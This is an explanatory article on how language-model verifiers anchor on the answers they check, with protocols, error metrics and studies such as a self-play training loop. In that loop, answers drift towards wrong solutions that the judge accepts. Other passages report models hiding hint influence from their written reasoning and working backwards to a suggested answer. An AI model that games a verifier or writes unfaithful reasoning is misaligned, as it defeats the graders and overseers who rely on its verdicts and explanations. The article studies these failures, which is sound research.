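# Anchoring of verifier models on the answer they are asked to check

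## What it means for a verifier to be anchored on an answer

A verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The candidate is the proposed answer, with or without the reasoning behind it, and the author is the person or model that produced it. A verifier is anchored when its own answer or verdict shifts towards the candidate more than the candidate justifies as evidence. An anchored verifier accepts mistakes that it would have avoided if it had worked on the problem alone.

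Developers rely on verifiers, which many papers call judges, when people cannot read every answer. One use is grading benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for comparing models. Another is training, where the verdict becomes the reward, so a model can learn to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses verifiers for both, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that replies YES or NO. The true answer is often available in grading and training, but usually not when a verifier checks new work by another model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case of this kind, in which one model writes 64 solutions to a problem and a verifier discards those it judges wrong.

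The word "anchoring" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. Subjects who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who started from 65 gave 45. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The starting point could also be the subjects' own unfinished work: with five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, students gave a median of 512, against 2,250 when the same product began with the 8. (The correct answer is 40,320.)

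### Protocols and measures

A jacket costs 80 pounds. The shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the jacket cost now? The right answer is 75 pounds, because the price rises to 100 and then falls by a quarter. Suppose the candidate answer is "The rise and the cut cancel out, so the price is still 80."

Under *show-and-score*, the verifier reads the problem and the candidate and returns a verdict, without a reference answer and without first settling on an answer of its own. The basic prompt of Zhou and colleagues, for example, tells the model to act as an impartial judge, look for mistakes, explain its thinking and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier can accept the candidate because the sentence about cancelling seems plausible, without working out the price.

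*Commit-first* also requires the verifier to write down its own final answer before it compares, though the candidate may be visible. Zhou and colleagues have a prompt for this too, which requires the model to solve the question and then refer to its own solution in the evaluation. If the verifier writes 75, its answer explicitly contradicts the candidate's 80. But because the candidate is in the same prompt, the verifier may instead write 80 and present it as its own answer.

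*Blind solving* prevents this. The verifier receives only the problem and produces the answer 75. A separate step compares 75 with the candidate answer, 80, and rejects the candidate because they differ.

In *reference-guided judging*, the verifier compares the candidate with a supplied answer, written by a person or a model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives its judge the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, but withholds the reasoning to avoid bias. If the reference is 75 and the candidate is 80, the verifier only has to check whether the two numbers are equal, but a verifier that follows the reference also repeats any mistake in it. In *self-reference*, the reference is the verifier's own answer from an earlier, separate call. The only difference from blind solving is that the verifier sees both answers when it gives its verdict, so it can still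 abandon its own.

To audit any of these protocols, researchers need an answer key that the verifier never sees. They use it to sort the candidates into correct and wrong ones, then calculate two error rates. The false-acceptance rate, often called the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. *Discrimination* is the share of correct candidates accepted minus the share of wrong candidates accepted. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. Zhou and colleagues report a true positive rate (correct candidates accepted) and a true negative rate (wrong candidates rejected); discrimination is the sum of the two minus one. *Solve accuracy* is the share of problems that the verifier answers correctly when it works alone.

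A verifier's raw agreement with the answer key is a poor measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, because agreement also depends on how many of the candidates are wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

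### Anchoring and evidence

A sensible verifier gives a candidate answer some weight because somebody worked on the problem to reach it. How much weight depends on how accurate the author is. Suppose the author is right 70% of the time and the verifier, working alone, is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten values.

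Suppose the verifier solves the problem and gets an answer different from the candidate. Either the author is right and the verifier wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), or the author is wrong and the verifier right (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or both are wrong in different ways (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054). These add up to 0.434, so the candidate is right with probability 0.14 / 0.434, about 0.32, and the verifier's answer is right with probability 0.24 / 0.434, about 0.55. The verifier should keep its answer and reject the candidate. If the two answers agree, then either both are right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or both gave the same wrong answer (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006), so the shared answer is right about 99% of the time.

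A better author changes the result:

| | Author right 70% of the time | Author right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree: candidate is right | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| They disagree: verifier is right | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| They disagree: neither is right | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| They agree: shared answer is right | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The verifier should defer to the author with 95% accuracy. On these assumptions, the candidate is more likely to be correct than the verifier's own answer whenever the author is more accurate than the verifier, and it is more likely right than wrong once the author's accuracy exceeds about 83%.

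A verifier that always defers to an author that is right 95% of the time accepts every candidate. Its verdicts are right 95% of the time, but it is useless as a check because it accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, which gives it a discrimination of zero. When the same verifier solves the problem blind, it accepts 80% of the correct candidates and 2% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 78 points. Only about 81% of its verdicts are right, however, because it rejects 20% of the correct candidates. Deferring is therefore better for a user who wants the likeliest answer, and blind solving is better for a user who wants to find errors.

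The calculations also depend heavily on the assumptions about errors. Many people who get the jacket problem wrong will say 80, and models may well make the same kinds of common mistakes. If every wrong answer were the same, agreement with the 70% author would raise the probability of a right answer only to 0.90.

Real verifiers seldom know how accurate the author is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore judge a change of answer by the support available when the model answers, whether or not the new answer is true. Their standard for a warranted change is Bayes' rule, the formula used in the calculations above, but they don't assume that models follow it. They tested four recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly by itself. They then added a claim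 in favour of the wrong option that another model judged most plausible, and varied who made the claim. Models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated track record improved. Telling the model that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference.

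This is good evidence that models treat a claim in the prompt partly as information, and that sycophancy can't fully explain why they adopt it. It doesn't show whether they give the information the right weight, because they could adopt claims more often when the source is more accurate and still adopt them too often at every level of accuracy.

Measuring the right weight takes more numbers from the model. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how probable an outcome X is, how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false, and finally how probable X is given E. The earlier replies fix what the last one ought to be:

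P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

The model's error is the distance between this value and the one it states. Atwell and colleagues also compare prompts that contain no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's opinion, to separate the extra shift towards the user from the shift that any opinion produces. They tested forecasts of how conversations would end and judgments of what is moral or culturally acceptable, and found excess shifts towards the user across several models. The damage was greatest where the model already moved too far on new evidence. The same method would suit verifiers, with the answer's author in place of the user. However, it tests a model's numbers only against each other, so a verifier that wrongly believed every author to be nearly infallible could pass.

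A verifier that rarely changes its judgment is not necessarily a good one, because it may also reject correct suggestions. In another comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 rejected many correct suggestions. When the team set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to the user in two small open models, the models also became less likely to accept true corrections from reliable sources. A remedy for anchoring can likewise make a verifier reject more correct answers, so a fall in false acceptances is hard to interpret without knowing how many correct candidates the verifier now rejects.

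### Testing for anchoring

The test for anchoring compares what the verifier answers alone with what it answers or accepts when it sees a candidate. Wrong candidates for problems that the verifier reliably solves give the clearest evidence. If a verifier gets 75 for the jacket in ten attempts out of ten and then accepts 80, neither difficulty nor chance explains the verdict. Repeated attempts matter because a verifier that was right once may be wrong the next time even without seeing a candidate. Average accuracy is not enough, because a verifier with 80% solve accuracy may nearly always solve some problems and nearly always fail others. On the hard ones, it would do well to defer even to the author who is right 70% of the time.

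Earlier work on anchoring in language models used this kind of comparison outside verification. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) casts a model as a manager who must choose what share of a budget to spend, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, the model is first asked whether the manager intends to spend more than, say, 87%; the control version omits that question. A program supplies the number, so it carries no information that would justify a shift towards it. At least some of the 20 models tested showed the bias.

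Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 forecasting questions with either a low or a high hint. Estimates were higher with the high hint in all but 11 of 162 comparisons, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint was enough to remove the effect. But many of the hints were last week's lowest and highest share price, or another player's forecast. A careful forecaster would use such information, so some of the difference may have been warranted. The candidate answer a verifier checks, or an earlier score or verdict in its prompt, is much more like these hints than like a random number from a spun wheel.

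A high acceptance rate for correct answers doesn't show that a verifier can tell them from wrong ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A model that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback would have a discrimination of 21 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, for a discrimination of 37 points. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so approving everything would have been correct more than 90% of the time.

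These figures show leniency, which need not involve anchoring. A lenient verifier has a low standard for correctness and may accept 80 for the jacket even when given 75 as the reference answer. An anchored verifier no longer reaches 75 on its own, so a trustworthy reference should help it. The programming task cannot separate the two because many different pieces of feedback are valid for the same program, so the verifier has no single answer of its own that anchoring could change.

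Missing knowledge can produce the same verdict as anchoring. A verifier that treats the two percentages as cancelling will answer 80 with or without a candidate. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, as a verifier, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, on problems where both models had made errors. A fixed degree of leniency cannot explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kind of error: weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones carry an early slip through a consistent argument. The verifier may have lacked the knowledge to detect the slip, or it may have had that knowledge and accepted the argument anyway. Only its answers to the same problems without a candidate could distinguish these cases.

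However, a verifier's solo answers are an imperfect guide to what it can check. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, had three models grade the steps of their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they graded correctly was higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would only match the share it had got right, so the models must have caught some of their errors. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) argues that even a wrong candidate answer can help, because checking it brings out the conditions it violates. This argument assumes that checking is easier than solving, which is truer of some problems than others. When checking is easier, seeing the candidate can improve the verifier's own answer, so a comparison of its answers with and without the candidate has to count gains as well as losses.

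Another rival explanation is that the verifier prefers its own text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which judges favoured answers for their position, their length or the judge's own authorship, and notes that an author could exploit such biases, which an average acceptance rate would not reveal. When one model is both author and verifier, self-preference is also easy to confuse with shared error, since a model that made a mistake once may make it again when it solves the problem afresh. The verifier's solo answers identify the shared errors. An experimenter can isolate the preference by giving the verifier the same wrong answer in its own wording and in another model's, and comparing how often it accepts each.

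## Judges that write their own solution: GPT-4 in 2023 and eleven models in 2025

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains some of the earliest evidence of anchored verifiers. The study tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in comparing chatbots' answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81%). But it graded answers to mathematics problems badly, including problems that it solved correctly when given the question alone.

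In one example, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. One chatbot answered $115 and another $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct, then wrote out a calculation with three correct subtotals and a wrong total, $100 + $90 + $90 = $295. When it solved the problem without the chatbots' answers, it got $280, so missing knowledge can't explain the verdict. GPT-4 also gave the verdict before the calculation, so the calculation could be little more than a justification.

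In another example, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than both. Both chatbots wrongly answered no. GPT-4, asked only to pick the better reply, called both accurate, although it answered the question correctly on its own. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, the other two judges in the study, showed a similar weakness.

### Three prompts and ten questions

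Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each answered by two small open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, for 20 trials per prompt. The team counted a failure when GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

The default prompt applies show-and-score to a pair, instructing GPT-4 to compare the two answers and explain its choice. The solve-first prompt uses commit-first, instructing GPT-4 to solve the question independently, step by step, and then compare both answers with its own. Later work also tested commit-first on a judge under attack from self-play. For the reference prompt, which uses self-reference, GPT-4 solved the question in a separate call, and the team then gave it that solution as the reference answer.

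| Prompt | Protocol | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Show-and-score | 14 of 20 |
| Solve first | Commit-first | 6 of 20 |
| Own earlier answer as reference | Self-reference | 3 of 20 |

The drop from 14 to 6 is probably real. If the two prompts were equally good and the trials independent, a difference this large would turn up about 3% of the time. A difference as large as the one between 6 and 3 would turn up about 45% of the time, so the experiment can't show that self-reference is better than commit-first. The trials aren't independent, though, because each question appears twice.

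The prompts also differ in ways unrelated to solving. The default prompt lists accuracy as one of six qualities to consider, along with creativity and level of detail. The other two mention only correctness and helpfulness, and include an instruction to identify and correct mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions.

The team also counted only the wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, not the correct ones it rejected, so discrimination cannot be calculated. The references GPT-4 wrote for itself can also be wrong, and later checks found errors in some of MT-Bench's references.

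A common safeguard for judges, which Zheng and colleagues also recommend, is to swap the order of the answers and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. This does little against anchoring, because a judge that follows a wrong answer in both orders gives the same verdict each time. Verdicts stayed the same 86% of the time on mathematics questions and 42% of the time on writing questions.

The solve-first prompt still failed in 6 trials. In one published case, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, since the integers run from −14 to 4. One chatbot answered 19 without showing any working, and the other derived the correct range but counted 20 integers in it. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, but it reproduced the second chatbot's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and marked 19 as wrong. Given only the question,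 GPT-4 split the range into two parts, counted 10 and 9 integers, and answered 19.

The prompt in this case also contained the right answer, but GPT-4 followed the answer that came with an argument. This suggests that a candidate's working can mislead a judge more than its final answer can, though one case that the team picked as an illustration is weak evidence.

### The solar-panel problem

OpenAI also advised developers to have the model solve the problem first, in a guide to prompting its GPT models. The guide was in circulation by August 2023, when KDnuggets summarised it in *Best Practices to Use OpenAI GPT Model* (2023). The guide's example is a student's estimate of the cost of a solar power installation. A bilingual copy on a Korean programmers' forum, *OpenAI의 GPT 모범 사례*, preserves the prompts and the model's replies.

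Land costs $100 per square foot and solar panels cost $250 per square foot. Maintenance costs a flat $100,000 a year plus $10 per square foot. For an installation of x square feet, the first year therefore costs:

100x + 250x + (100,000 + 10x) = 360x + 100,000

The student writes 100x instead of 10x in the maintenance line and gets 450x + 100,000. For an installation of 1,000 square feet, the correct total is $460,000 and the student's is $550,000.

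The mistake is easy to miss because everything after it is right. The student's three terms add up to 450x, so a verifier that checks only whether the total follows from the lines above it will find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, it has to go back to the terms of the maintenance contract or work out the cost itself. In the guide's example, the model accepts the student's solution when the prompt asks only whether it is correct. When the prompt tells it to solve the problem before judging the solution, the model gets 360x + 100,000 and points out the error.

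The guide also has a version with separate calls, meant for tutoring programs that should not reveal the answer to the student. The first call contains only the problem. In the next, the model receives the problem, its own solution and the student's solution, and compares the two solutions. This is self-reference, and OpenAI points out that it keeps the student's attempt from biasing the model's solution. The guide gives no error rates for any of these prompts.

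Some people who tried the solar-panel example found that the solve-first prompt didn't work reliably. On the forum of DeepLearning.AI, which offers courses on prompting, one user reported in the thread *Wrong answer on example* that the model correctly calculated 360x + 100,000 but then answered yes when asked whether the student's solution was the same, and graded the student as correct. In another thread, *Wrong answer for student's math answer from chatgpt*, several users got the same wrong grade, and some fixed it by adding "Let's think step by step" before the model's solution.

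These reports are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often the prompt succeeded. In the first, the model solved the problem correctly but made a mistake when comparing its solution with the student's, so copying did not cause the failure. A short program that compared the two formulas would have rejected the student's answer. Blind solving therefore has an advantage over self-reference wherever answers are simple enough for a program to compare.

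Solve-first prompts became common anyway. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested several judges, including the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own reference answer before analysing the two responses it has to compare. Using GPT-4o, it scored 75% on mathematics but 57% over the whole benchmark.

### Why a visible answer affects the solution

Telling a model to solve a problem independently doesn't remove the candidate from its input. A language model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If that text contains a derivation, the model is likely to repeat it. This is the simplest explanation of why GPT-4 counted 20 integers.

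A model can also reason backwards from a suggested answer without copying anything. Suppose the jacket costs 80 pounds, rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, and the candidate answer is 80. The verifier correctly raises the price to 100. It then needs a cut of 20 pounds to reach 80, so it writes that 25% of 80 is 20 and that 100 − 20 = 80. The arithmetic is right at every step, but the verifier has taken 25% of the original price instead of the increased one because that leads to the suggested answer.

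Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of backwards reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced the internal computations that produced its output and compared them with the reasoning it wrote down. In some cases the model performed the steps it described. In others it made up the steps without regard for truth, or worked backwards from a person's hint to reach the answer the person had suggested. This shows that backwards reasoning happens in at least one model, but not how often it happens when a model grades someone else's answer.

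Reading the verifier's solution is not a reliable way to tell whether the candidate influenced it. In an experiment described in DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them in their written reasoning. A verifier's solution may therefore look independent even when the candidate determined its conclusion.

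More reasoning might help, since a longer solution gives the model more chances to notice a mistake. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on management decisions. The study gave seven models from four families 30 scenarios, five for each of six biases, from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. Where their settings allowed it, the study set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens for reasoning models, which reason in a hidden or separate passage before they answer.

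Each model chose an option on a numbered scale, ten times with the biasing detail in the prompt and ten times without it. The bias score is the difference between the two average choices divided by the length of the scale, and it is positive if the choices shifted in the same direction as people's do. Of the six biases, only anchoring shifted choices in the human direction. Its effect size was 1.89, so the average shift was nearly twice its standard deviation.

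Longer thinking did not reduce anchoring, nor did it reliably reduce any model's overall bias. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five relevant scenarios. However, all five would move in the same direction by chance one time in 16, and Kraishan's test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The amount of thinking also varied less than the limits did. At the highest limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 tokens on average. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at every limit above zero, so its results compare a little thinking with none. And the scenarios have no correct answer for a model to check its work against, whereas a long solution to a mathematics problem can run into a contradiction. I expect reasoning to help more on mathematics problems, as it did for GPT-4 on the ten MT-Bench questions, but Kraishan's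 results are a good reason not to assume that a longer solution is more independent.

### Eleven judges and 21 tasks

GPT-4's results on ten questions are little evidence of how widespread the problem is. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test whether a model that can solve a problem can also judge other models' answers to it. By their account, *JudgeBench* had reported a strong correlation between the two abilities, while another earlier study had argued that they need not go together.

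Three weaker models, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the candidate answers. The eleven judges were Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B. Of the 21 tasks, 14 were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Three were sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and two variants), and four used chat questions with recorded human preferences as the standard of correctness. Each task had 100 questions, and all three weaker models answered each one, so each judge had 6,300 candidates to check. Every judge first answered the questions itself, then judged the candidates one at a time, reasoning step by step before replying "correct" or "incorrect".

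Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. Each judge also did better on the problems it had solved than on those it had failed. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on the problems it had solved and 33% on the others. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted candidates that are correct) with recall (the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts).

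This does not prove that judges use what they know. Questions that one model can solve tend to be easy for other models too, so more of the candidates are correct, and F1 rises with the share of correct candidates. A judge that accepted every candidate would have an F1 of 89% if 80% of them were correct and 33% if 20% were. It could produce a gap as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B without checking anything.

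Lin and colleagues therefore split the results four ways, by whether the judge had solved the problem and whether the candidate was correct:

| | Candidate correct | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge had solved the problem | Judge usually accepts, rightly | Judge often accepts, against its own answer |
| Judge had failed the problem | Judge usually accepts, rightly, despite its own wrong answer | Judge often accepts, wrongly |

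Judges' accuracy depended more on whether the candidate answer was correct than on whether the judge had solved the problem. They did well on correct answers and much worse on incorrect ones.

The top right cell is the most useful for detecting anchoring, because there the judge had the right answer and the candidate contradicted it. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% in this cell. This figure is labeled accuracy in the chart's caption but F1 in the text. If it is accuracy, the two models accepted about two in five wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash did considerably better. On the writing questions from MT-Bench, the best judge scored 44%.

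Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for these verdicts overall. It probably accounts for some of them, because the record of which problems each judge solved is based on one attempt per question.

Lin and colleagues also measured over-acceptance, the share of candidates that a judge calls correct minus the share that are correct. Weighted by the number of candidates in each task, the judges' averages ranged from 11 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 22 (Mistral Large 2). Over-acceptance was smallest on GSM8K, at 1 to 7 points, where the judges could solve nearly every problem. It was 11 to 22 points on MMLU-Pro and 23 to 36 on MT-Bench writing.

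These figures understate the number of mistakes, because wrongly rejecting a correct candidate cancels out wrongly accepting a wrong one. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates are correct, and a judge accepts 55 of those and 25 of the 40 wrong ones. It accepts 80 in total, 20 more than are correct, so its over-acceptance is 20 points. But its false-acceptance rate is 62.5%.

### Partial correlation between solving and judging

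To examine more closely whether judges use their own answers, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts for each question and candidate answer: whether the judge solved the question alone (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the candidate answer was correct (A). A correlation of 1 between G and J would mean that the judge's verdicts are right on exactly the questions it can solve, while a correlation of 0 would mean that they are right equally often whether or not it can solve the question.

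A alone can produce this correlation. On an easy question, the author and the judge both tend to get the right answer, so a judge that accepts nearly everything usually gives the right verdict. On a hard question, both tend to be wrong, so accepting the candidate is usually a mistake. G and J therefore rise and fall together even if the judge never uses its own knowledge.

Partial correlation corrects for this. It first works out how well the candidate's correctness predicts whether the judge solves the question, and how well it predicts whether the verdict is right. It then removes both predictions and measures whether what remains still goes together. Where r is the ordinary correlation between two of the facts, the formula is:

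r(G, J given A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²)]

Suppose that solving has a correlation of 0.4 with both judging and candidate correctness, and that judging and candidate correctness have a correlation of 0.5. Controlling for candidate correctness, the partial correlation between solving and judging is (0.4 − 0.2) / √(0.84 × 0.75), or about 0.25, which is more than a third lower than the original 0.4.

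Lin and colleagues report a partial correlation for each of the eleven judges on each of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and MT-Bench writing. Of these 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro they ranged from 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Even a verifier that relied entirely on its own answers wouldn't always reach a partial correlation of 1, because it can correctly reject a wrong candidate answer when its own answer is a different wrong one. For example, a blind solver that is right 80% of the time, checking an author that is right 70% of the time, would have a partial correlation of about 0.85 if their errors were independent and spread over ten wrong answers. The judges on MMLU-Pro were far below that, so their verdicts seem to have depended only weakly on the answers they would have given alone.

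### Giving judges their own answers

Lin and colleagues tested self-reference as a remedy. They gave each judge the answer it had produced when solving the question alone, labelled as a reference answer. In their example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The judge's earlier answer is 17, which is right, and the candidate's is 11.

The prompt also includes an instruction to solve the question again, step by step, and compare the new answer with both the reference and the candidate. So the experiment combines self-reference with commit-first. The judge can see the candidate while writing its second solution, so it could still abandon its first answer.

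The judges mostly followed their first answers. The partial correlation between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average, leaving 22 of the 33 values above 0.5. The values ranged from 0.41 to 0.59 on MMLU-Pro. On MT-Bench writing, most were above 0.8, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.93.

This is evidence that the judges were not merely lenient, because they changed many of their verdicts when they were given their own answers. However, the label "reference answer" may have contributed to the changes, since a judge might defer to anything called that, and Lin and colleagues did not tell the judges that the references were their own work.

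A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better judging. If a judge uses its own answer as the reference and accepts only candidates that match it, how well it judges will depend on whether it solved the question correctly. When a question has only two possible answers, the link is perfect, because a judge with the wrong answer rejects every correct candidate and accepts every wrong one. That probably explains why the correlations were so high on the writing questions, where the standard is a human preference, and lower on MMLU-Pro, where each question has many possible wrong answers.

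The F1 scores are a better guide to whether the judging improved. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging for judges that solved more than about 50% of the problems themselves, but did worse for judges below that level.

A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold at all. Suppose an ordinary judge accepts 95% of correct candidates and 45% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 50 points. Compare it with a self-reference judge that always follows its own answer on questions with ten options, and suppose that its errors are independent of the author's and spread evenly over the nine wrong options:

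| Solve accuracy | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 7% | 33 points |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 44 points |
| 60% | 60% | 4% | 56 points |
| 80% | 80% | 2% | 78 points |

Self-reference nearly eliminates false acceptances at every level of accuracy, but the judge also rejects each correct candidate that it could not have produced itself. Here it performs as well as ordinary judging at a solve accuracy of about 55%. This threshold is close to the observed 50% partly by luck, because Lin and colleagues measured F1, and the errors of real models are not independent. The threshold would be higher if the ordinary judge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Lin and colleagues warn that it will differ between datasets.

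They recommend self-reference for judges with high solve accuracy in the subject, especially when no trusted reference answer is available. But measuring that accuracy requires some questions from the subject with known answers. They tested only verdicts on single answers in single-turn exchanges, so the threshold may not apply to comparisons between two answers, such as those GPT-4 made on the MT-Bench questions.

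## A judge attacked by self-play, and the effect of committing to an answer first

GPT-4 in 2023 and the eleven judges tested by Lin and colleagues checked answers from models that were simply trying to get the questions right. A judge faces a harder test in training, because the author learns from its verdicts and can drift towards whichever wrong answers it accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, built such a loop, measured how far the judge's approval moved away from the truth, and compared several ways of making the judge check. (This is a different Zhou from the lead author of *Variation in Verification*.)

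### The training loop

In the main experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, both writes and judges the answers. In each round it answers 128 training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, four times each. It then reads the question and each answer, without a reference answer, and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more counts as acceptance. Zhou pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trains the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A run has two rounds of at most 96 training steps. The audit uses GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, whose true answers never appear in any prompt.

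Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

The judge's starting error rates help explain this. Before training, it accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since four in five answers were wrong, about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong, as were nearly all of those it rejected. Most training pairs therefore probably taught the model to distinguish wrong answers the judge accepted from wrong answers it rejected. After training, in the run with the least inflation, the judge still accepted about 96% of correct answers but also accepted 91% of wrong ones. Its discrimination, the gap between these two rates, fell from 31 points to 6.

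The same model writes and judges the answers, so training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. Zhou tested this by having the untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89% on a subset of 128 test questions, so the answers themselves had changed. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out, contained arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than the earlier ones.

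In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and training method the same but rewarded exact matches with the true answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. Rewarding the judge's verdict instead raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The inflation therefore comes from training on the verdicts, not from the training method.

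The 20% accuracy comes from the set-up. Qwen3-4B can solve over 90% of these problems, but Zhou switched off its reasoning mode and told it to return only a short structured record with two fields, the final answer and a trace of the working. If the model fills in the fields in the order the prompt lists them, it must answer before doing any working. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

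A short calculation shows why accurate authors leave less room for inflation. Let a be the author's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f its false-acceptance rate. The judge accepts a × t + (1 − a) × f of all answers, so:

gap = acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, and it reaches that limit only if the judge accepts every answer. When the author is right 20% of the time, the gap can be as large as 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. The limit falls to 12 points when the author is right 88% of the time. Current models rarely fail at grade-school arithmetic, so in practice the danger is in problems that the author often gets wrong.

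### Other judges and a panel of three

Zhou gave the same answers to judges that were not used in training. The figures below, from before and after training, are for the run with the least inflation.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the author itself | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
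| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

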